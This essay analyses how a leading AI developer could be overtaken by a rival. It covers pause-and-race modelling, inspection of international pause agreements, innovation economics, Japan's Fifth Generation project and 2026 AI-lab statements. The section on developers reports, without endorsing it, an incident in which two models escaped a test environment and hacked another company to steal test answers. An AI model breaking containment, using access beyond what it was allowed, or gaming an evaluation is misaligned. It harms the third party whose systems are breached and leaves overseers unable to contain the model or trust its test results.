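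The wider gap still gives the leader some protection. A method equal to ten months of progress at the old pace would let the follower overtake the leader at the narrower gap but not at the wider one. If the leader later stopped, the follower would need about 17 months to catch up instead of 12. But both developers reach any dangerous level of capability sooner, with less safety research done by then.

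Gan compares several policies by the risk that either country causes a catastrophe when the follower races at full speed. The result depends on what happens once the leader reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In one version, the leader can then end the danger from the follower too. In the other, the follower continues until it also reaches that level.

| Leader's policy | Risk if the first to arrive ends the danger | Risk if the follower carries on |
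|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause for safety research, then full speed | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on capability, 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% on capability, 25% on safety throughout | 67% | 67% |
| Slow down only when the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling does worse than racing because it slows the leader near the end, when both countries' AI is most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. By this reasoning, a leader that can slow down for months to be cautious should do so early. That conflicts somewhat with the idea that safety researchers learn more from more powerful models, which would favour pausing late.

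The drop from 80% to 29% depends on the assumption that the leader's arrival ends the danger from the follower, perhaps because the leader uses its AI defensively. Without that assumption, the pause hardly helps. The risks are also illustrative inputs, so the ranking matters more than the numbers.

Losing the lead isn't permanent in Gan's model either. If the leader waits 36 months, the follower passes it, but then has nobody to copy and slows down. The leader restarts with all the chips it installed while waiting and still arrives first, in month 39.6. A follower that took the lead with a better method of its own wouldn't slow down, at least until the old leader learned the method. The model is a good guide to Chinese developers if they mostly copy American ones, but a poor guide to the surprise breakthrough that leaders say they fear.

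### Ways to protect a lead without racing

A leader can reduce the danger of being leapfrogged by copying rivals' breakthroughs faster. Suppose it could copy half of all overtaking methods before the rival did lasting damage with them. The yearly danger would drop from 3% to 1.5%, and the three-year risk from 8.6% to 4.4%. Finishing a year early without copying faster would lower the risk only to 5.8%. A leader that copies quickly could spend an extra year on safety, for four years in total, and still face a risk of only 5.8%.

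To copy a rival quickly, a leader needs people who read obscure papers, teams that can test an outside idea within days, and managers willing to drop their own projects. Copying works best when rivals publish their methods, as DeepSeek did. If a rival keeps its method secret, the leader can only study its products, hire its staff or work out the idea independently.

The leader could also spread its research over more approaches, which would make it more likely to already have the rival's idea. Under Gan's square-root rule, moving 5% of research compute to unusual methods would slow the main work by about 2.5%, or nearly a month over three years. If the yearly risk of being leapfrogged is 3%, that delay adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the side projects gave the leader a one-in-ten chance of already having the rival's method, they would remove 0.8 points.

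Gundlach and colleagues warned that the most valuable ideas may look ordinary in small tests, so small side projects could still miss them. But an unknown group with few chips would miss them too, and the leader would need little compute to look for the methods such a group could find.

Reserve compute would help a leader copy a challenger's new method faster. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that developers with a tenth of the compute would go through an AI-driven research boom about six times more slowly, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. By that estimate, a leader with ten times a challenger's chips could repeat six months of the challenger's work in about one month, once it knew the method. Until then, it could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research.

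A reserve also has drawbacks. In an objection the AI Futures Project discusses, Tom Davidson calls compute that an agreement keeps out of capability research "dry tinder", because countries could quickly redirect it to that research if the agreement collapsed. A rival that sees a large reserve can't tell whether the leader is keeping it for defence or to sprint ahead.

Better security helps against followers that copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion increases the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader used the extra time for a longer pause, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18% in the version where the leader's arrival ends the danger. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for limits on chip sales, adds only 1.3 months. Barnett similarly concludes that American export controls are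 unlikely to slow rivals' progress in algorithms much, because many useful ideas need little compute.

Security can't stop a rival from making its own breakthrough, but a rival that can't get the leader's methods starts further back and needs a bigger breakthrough to overtake. That helps most if big breakthroughs are much rarer than small ones. Security also doesn't slow the leader's safety work, which makes it a more attractive response than racing, though it may be too late for a company to build defences that can keep out a determined state.

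### Agreements and secret progress

If the leader and its rival both stop, the leader can be careful without giving up its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It proposes that the two countries halt together and bring in the rest of the world. The difficulty is making sure nobody continues in secret.

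Gan models this as a game between two countries that agree to a 36-month pause. Each scores 2.5 if both keep to it and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances and gets away with it scores 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back to 1.0. So if the chance of getting caught is 32%, cheating is worth

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

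which is no better than keeping the agreement. Inspectors don't have to catch most cheats to deter them.

Monitoring has to detect cheating before the follower can reach the leader's frozen level. That takes 12 months at the start of the pause, but both countries keep installing chips, so the window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring for the same 32%. With Gan's costs, monitoring is no longer worthwhile once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

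| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't copy | Never holds |

The values 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 are invented, so the months aren't forecasts. Gan also notes that the cheating follower in this example would pass the leader's frozen level but not reach the final goal first. The agreement needs protection from such cheating only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself.

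A secret new algorithm would make the window even shorter. In the simplified version of the model, a method worth four months of progress would cut the first day's window from 12 months to about 6.4, below the 6.9 that the agreement needs. The agreement would fail from the start if the leader thought such a method was likely.

Whether inspectors could detect a new algorithm depends on how much compute it needs. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Groups of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to be in monitored buildings, so inspectors would see a method that needed thousands of chips. But half of the pretraining innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and Byrnes's imagined brain-like system would train on about ten. Its training run, at roughly 2 × 10²² operations,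 would need approval, but it could take place in an unmonitored building, where no inspector would notice if the developer hadn't requested it.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters and calls them "effectively undetectable". The paper lists 28 other ways to check on research. Many involve monitoring people instead of chips, since only tens of thousands of people may have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, as they can interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator has done since 2010, paying out more than $2 billion. Inspectors could also test each developer's models for improvements that its declared methods don't explain, though this would reveal a new algorithm only after someone had used it.

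Small clusters become more dangerous as algorithms improve, because each year they can train more capable systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that detecting hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as compute limits get lower. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists progress in algorithms and new paradigms among the changes governments would find almost impossible to reverse. Barnett argues that any halt of more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips.

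The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different kind of agreement, which would let development continue slowly until about 2040 under joint inspection by the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on Astral Codex Ten, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the summary says no such deal could work once a university-sized computer could train a dangerous AI.

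Under the proposal, developers would publish their methods and keep only their models private. This would make it hard for a rival to leapfrog the leader, because that requires keeping an efficient method secret. It would also give everyone any method that worked on a few chips. One commenter on the proposal wanted to restrict research instead and have Chinese and American officials monitor each other's laboratories. Another replied that if those laboratories found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know it and could run it in secret, so the deal would probably break down.

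Restrictions could still make the discovery much less likely. Scher guesses that if governments made advanced AI research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If the chance of finding an overtaking method fell in proportion, a yearly risk of 3% would become 0.3% or less, and it would take at least thirty years to reach the 8.6% risk that the racing leader faced over three. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who carried on would include governments with secret laboratories and plenty of chips. It also becomes less reliable every year as AI systems get better at research, since a hidden group could run copies of them to replace the researchers who had quit, and inspectors can't question or track AI systems as they can people.

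## How leaders have acted when they feared being leapfrogged

A leader that fears being overtaken may race even if racing does little to protect it. Economists have studied the related question of whether companies in ordinary industries innovate faster when their rivals are close.

### Rivals at the same level

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied the patents of 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, and averaged the results for each of seventeen industries. They measured competition by profit margins, because a company with strong competitors can't charge much more than its costs. Patenting peaked in industries where companies kept about 5% of sales as profit after paying for their capital. It was lower where margins were higher and where competition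 had left almost no profit, so the graph looks like an upside-down U.

Innovation can also change the level of competition, so Aghion and colleagues checked the result using changes in competition that governments had caused. Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, the European single market and several rulings against monopolies changed competition in some industries more than in others, and the curve had the same shape in this check as well.

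They also measured how far the average company in each industry lagged behind the most productive one. Industries with small gaps patented more at every level of competition.

Their explanation is that firms that are level with each other innovate to escape competition. Suppose two firms share a market, and a firm one step ahead earns 0.5 a year while its follower earns nothing. Firms that are level earn 0.25 each if they keep prices high together, and nothing if they undercut each other. The follower can catch up through its own research and by copying the leader for free, at a rate of 0.3 steps a year. The table applies the paper's formulas to these invented numbers.

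| Profit of each firm when level | Research by each level firm (steps a year) | Research by a follower (steps a year) | Average progress in the industry (steps a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.785 |
| 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.804 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.790 |

Fiercer competition makes level firms work harder, because they earn so little while level. It discourages a follower, because the most a follower can win is a place level with the leader. It also means that one firm is ahead more of the time (73% in the last row, against 58% in the first), so the follower's discouragement matters more.

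The leader in this model does no research, but only because Aghion and colleagues assume that a follower gets the leader's old technology whenever the leader advances, so the leader can never be more than one step ahead. The model therefore can't show how hard a worried leader would work. The patent data do fit today's leading AI companies, which are a few months apart and have reason to hurry even if nobody finds a new paradigm. For a developer two years ahead of everyone, the same data would suggest a slower pace.

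Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied Intel and AMD, which together sold 95% of the processors in personal computers, though AMD's chips were clearly worse until about 2000. They used quarterly prices, speeds and market shares from 1993 to 2004 to estimate how much buyers valued a faster chip and how productive each company's research was. They then simulated the industry as if AMD had never existed.

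In the simulation without AMD, Intel improved its chips 4.2% faster and spent about twice as much on research as the two companies together spent in the simulation with AMD. Buyers were still worse off by about $12 billion a year because prices were 50% higher.

Without a rival, Intel would still have improved its chips quickly because processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel had to persuade people who already owned one of its chips to buy another. As a monopolist, it could also have charged more for each improvement, which would have made research more profitable. A leader can therefore innovate quickly even without a rival.

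The result depends on the market. In other simulations, competition sped up innovation when buyers cared a lot about quality and little about price, or when many people were buying for the first time. AI companies rent out most of their models and are still gaining customers, so the 4.2% probably doesn't carry over to them. Goettler and Gordon also simulated two equally capable companies that couldn't learn from each other. One fell so far behind that it stopped doing research, and the other then cut back its own, much as the patent-race models predict.

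### Japan's plan to pass the United States

Intel and AMD made the same kind of chip, but in the early 1980s Japan set out to overtake the United States with a different kind of computer.

Japan had built its computers by following American and British designs. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to change that. The ministry called it the Fifth Generation because engineers had counted four generations of computer, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The new machine was meant to reason and to have many processors working at once.

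The Japanese planned to use logic programming, in which the programmer gives the computer facts and rules instead of the usual list of instructions, and the machine works out what follows. Given that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Carl's father and that a father's mother is a grandmother, the machine would conclude that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Workstations of the time could make about 100,000 such inferences a second, and MITI wanted between 100 million and a billion.

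The project was small for its ambition. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. Other accounts put the total cost between $320 million and $400 million, partly because they convert the yen at different rates. IBM alone spent $1.5 billion on research in 1982, more than thirty times the project's average annual spending.

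The Japanese were open about all of this. They wanted to answer the complaint that Japan used foreign knowledge without adding to it, so they promised to share their results with researchers abroad, and they invited Britain to take part. A leader today might learn much less about a rival that has a new method.

### The alarm in Washington and London

The alarm owed a lot to a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They had visited Japan and concluded that it was about to dominate artificial intelligence, an American invention. According to *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American response by Roland and Shiman (2002), other computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little". Congress and popular magazines took him seriously. Creative Computing (1984) told its readers that Japan's planned "miracle product"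 was knowledge itself.

A group of American companies moved first, forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in January 1983 to do research together. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Congress helped in 1984 by cutting the antitrust liability of such ventures to a third of its normal level.

The largest response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research for the American military. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The agency wanted to use them in a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run naval battles. The programme eventually cost about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice as much as the project that had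 frightened Congress.

Britain turned down the Japanese invitation and began its own Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and covered chips, software, AI and how people use computers. The European Community started a programme called ESPRIT. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey as responses to "Japan's challenge".

In Congress, fear of being leapfrogged led to pressure for more spending. In April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista said he should spend substantially more.

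But Cooper and his head of computing research, Robert Kahn, didn't share the fear. They had been to Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later admitted using the threat anyway: "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." In the plan's summary, DARPA justified the programme by the need to fight larger armies and didn't mention Japan. Kahn mostly wanted to build up American computer science, and Cooper wanted a flagship programme for his years at the agency.

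Cooper and Kahn had some reason to remember themselves as unworried, since Roland and Shiman interviewed them after the Japanese project had disappointed. Their account is still believable, because many experts were sceptical of the project at the time. The officials who knew the most about the project were the least afraid of it, even though they had the most to gain from the fear it caused. Feigenbaum also had a stake in that fear, since he had long received DARPA money and recommended the agency to Congress as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan.

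### Why Japan never passed the United States

In June 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone. That week the *New York Times* quoted the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, as saying that critics now attacked it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals" (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The team did build several parallel machines that ran logic programs. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whom the organisers invited to judge the project, described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by logic programmers, who stood up one after another to ask MITI's officials to extend the project.

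Ordinary computers had improved faster than the project's designers expected. They had thought single processors would reach their limits, so that only machines with many processors could keep getting faster. But companies such as Intel went on improving standard chips, and by the time the Japanese had finished a specialised machine, customers could usually buy a faster general-purpose one. The designers also hadn't foreseen the shift to graphical interfaces and the internet. Americans had envied MITI's ability to stick to a long-term plan, but that ability kept it pursuing an approach the industry had abandoned.

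The other weakness was the plan to put knowledge into machines by hand, which the Americans shared. Strategic Computing relied on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had taken twenty person-years of work for 475 rules. Gwern notes in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, that DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules. That would have taken more than 1,200 person-years at MYCIN's pace, so the agency was counting on a much faster way to write rules. Computers became fast enough, but the rules never worked at that scale and could not handle sight and sound.

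The United States stayed ahead without matching Japan's bet on its Fifth Generation computer project. In a 1983 review for the Pentagon, Frederick Brooks, who had led the software for IBM's most important computer, said he feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that weren't ready to be solved. He recommended more powerful microcomputers, which the market was already producing, and machines of that kind made the Japanese project obsolete.

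The American money wasn't all wasted. Gwern credits Strategic Computing with proving that computers with thousands of processors could work and sell. It also supported MOSIS, a service that made experimental chips for researchers for a few hundred dollars each, and funded forerunners of today's driverless vehicles. A logistics program from the same effort reportedly saved more during the 1991 Gulf War than all of Strategic Computing had cost, although that claim is hard to check and one version comes from a DARPA director.

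By 1983, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in televisions and were gaining fast in memory chips, so there was a good case that Japan would win. But they had done this by making the same products better and more cheaply, and Congress treated their success at catching up as evidence that Japan could also leapfrog. People who expect China to overtake the United States in AI because it has caught up so fast may be making the same mistake.

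Congress mainly gave up money by hurrying, though some critics saw Strategic Computing as a thinly veiled plan to build "killer robots". Congress's reaction therefore doesn't show how much safety a leader in AI would give up.

### What AI developers have said and done

American AI companies have had one famous surprise from a trailing developer, DeepSeek. They kept buying chips faster than ever afterwards, but they had been doing so before it too. Google rushed out a chatbot after ChatGPT, but it was responding to a product a rival had already released. Neither case shows how leaders behave when they fear a method they haven't seen, so most of the evidence has to come from their policies and public statements.

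On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent American regulators a draft S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Companies have to list anything in an S-1 that could seriously hurt their business, and they routinely warn that a competitor might develop better technology. They would include this warning whether or not executives worried about it, so it is weak evidence that fear of being leapfrogged drove their decisions.

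Anthropic's filing is more informative about its own speed. In an amended version in November, a day after releasing Fable 5.2, the company said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which concerns Anthropic's own pace regardless of what its rivals are doing. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones.

OpenAI's safety policy also ties a pause in development to how dangerous its own models are, not to how far ahead the company is. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI has pledged to pause development of a system that reaches its highest risk level, "critical", until it can build better controls.

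That pledge has already come under strain. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that the models may have crossed the "critical" line. OpenAI didn't confirm this at the time, but has since rated the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "critical", and in December the UK AI Security Institute reported test results that support that rating. OpenAI released both models anyway. It may have judged its controls good enough, which the pledge allows, but a company under competitive pressure would be tempted to reach the same judgment.

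OpenAI paused training briefly after the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model involved. It was no more than a few months ahead of any rival, so by the leapfrogging argument stopping was very risky. It still released GPT-6 Astra in September and shared first place in November. That suggests a developer can pause briefly without falling behind, even in a close race, although nobody outside the company knows how much work stopped.

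The American government imposed another interruption. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had the top public model again by November. The suspension stopped customers from using the models, though, and Anthropic's researchers could probably keep working. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, couldn't take full advantage because the government had held it back too.

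On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It said Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was afraid of what AI companies, including itself, might build. It wanted others to stop at the same time because a company that stopped alone would lose ground to the rest.

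### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading companies made a similar appeal on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

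The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and called it the most important open letter in years. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

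The signatories didn't promise to slow down or ask anyone else to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but want to be able to have one. Nolan finds the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because American AI policy is unsettled. On a harsher reading, a company loses nothing by saying that it would slow down if everyone else did, as long as it expects that others won't. The letter would be better evidence that companies are willing to slow down if one of them had accepted inspections in advance or named the point at which it would stop.

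Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further than the letter, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Another, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might accept catastrophic risks.

The signatories said no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", meaning pressure from known rivals close enough to take customers or the lead within months. Policymakers who oppose a slowdown talk mostly about China, whose open-weight models Axios describes as closing the gap. Amodei raised a similar danger a few days before the letter, in a statement about open-weight models that Willison quotes. He warned of authoritarian governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US" and called for a crackdown on distillation. Distillation is a way of catching up, but a rival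 with more powerful models would have overtaken the United States by some means.

None of these people gave the threat of an unknown group with an unknown method as their reason to keep going, though they may still worry about it. An executive might not want to tell investors that a dozen people with a good idea could make a $100 billion company obsolete, and it is easier to ask a government for help against China than against an unidentified competitor.

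Their proposal is better evidence of what they fear than their silence. An agreement to pace the leading developers would do little about a group that nobody has noticed, and could even help it by holding everyone else back. A leader that mainly feared hidden challengers should dislike the idea, unless it expected the new tools to find them too. Senior researchers wouldn't have asked for it in such numbers if they thought the most dangerous rival was one they couldn't see.

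Some of the people who might leapfrog the leaders also signed, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions employees of two other small companies, Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories. Sutskever's signature doesn't bind him to reveal a new method or to delay using one, but at least one person who could plausibly surprise the leaders has publicly supported being able to slow down.

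### Other reasons to keep going

A company can have strong reasons to hurry, such as profit, even if it is sure that nobody could permanently overtake it. Customers can switch between AI models in an afternoon, so a company that stops improving soon loses sales.

Investors add to the pressure. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the two companies' rush to go public as a contest for money that could decide who gets the most compute. The first to sell shares would have an immediate advantage in paying for chips, data centres and staff. A company needs impressive models to raise the money to train its next ones, so it is hard to step out of that cycle for a year.

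*Fortune* reported in October that Anthropic's founders would keep control of almost every shareholder decision and that a trust would elect most of the board, so future shareholders won't be able to vote for the company to move faster. But they can still refuse to buy more shares, which may matter more to a company that needs so much capital. Governments face this pressure too, since roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios. A president who supported a long pause would have to explain its effect on people's pensions.

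Prestige is harder to measure, but Cooper's wish for a flagship programme shows that it can matter even when the stated reason is a foreign threat. Researchers who have worked for years towards a machine that outthinks people presumably also want to be there when one is built.

Many of them also sincerely believe in AI's benefits. The letter opens with the hope that AI could help create a dramatically better future. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases would expect a year's delay to mean more deaths, and would have a reason to hurry even without competitors.

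Fear of being overtaken and the wish for profit sometimes lead to different behaviour, so a leader's actions can give some evidence of its motive. A leader that cared only about staying ahead would sell less and keep its best systems private so that rivals couldn't get access to them. If it especially feared an unknown method, it would also put compute into neglected ideas.

The companies hold some things back, including OpenAI's best model, and they may have teams exploring unusual methods that outsiders wouldn't see. But they still sell models close to their best, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's November release within about a week. This looks more like two companies competing for the same customers than a leader guarding against an unknown rival.
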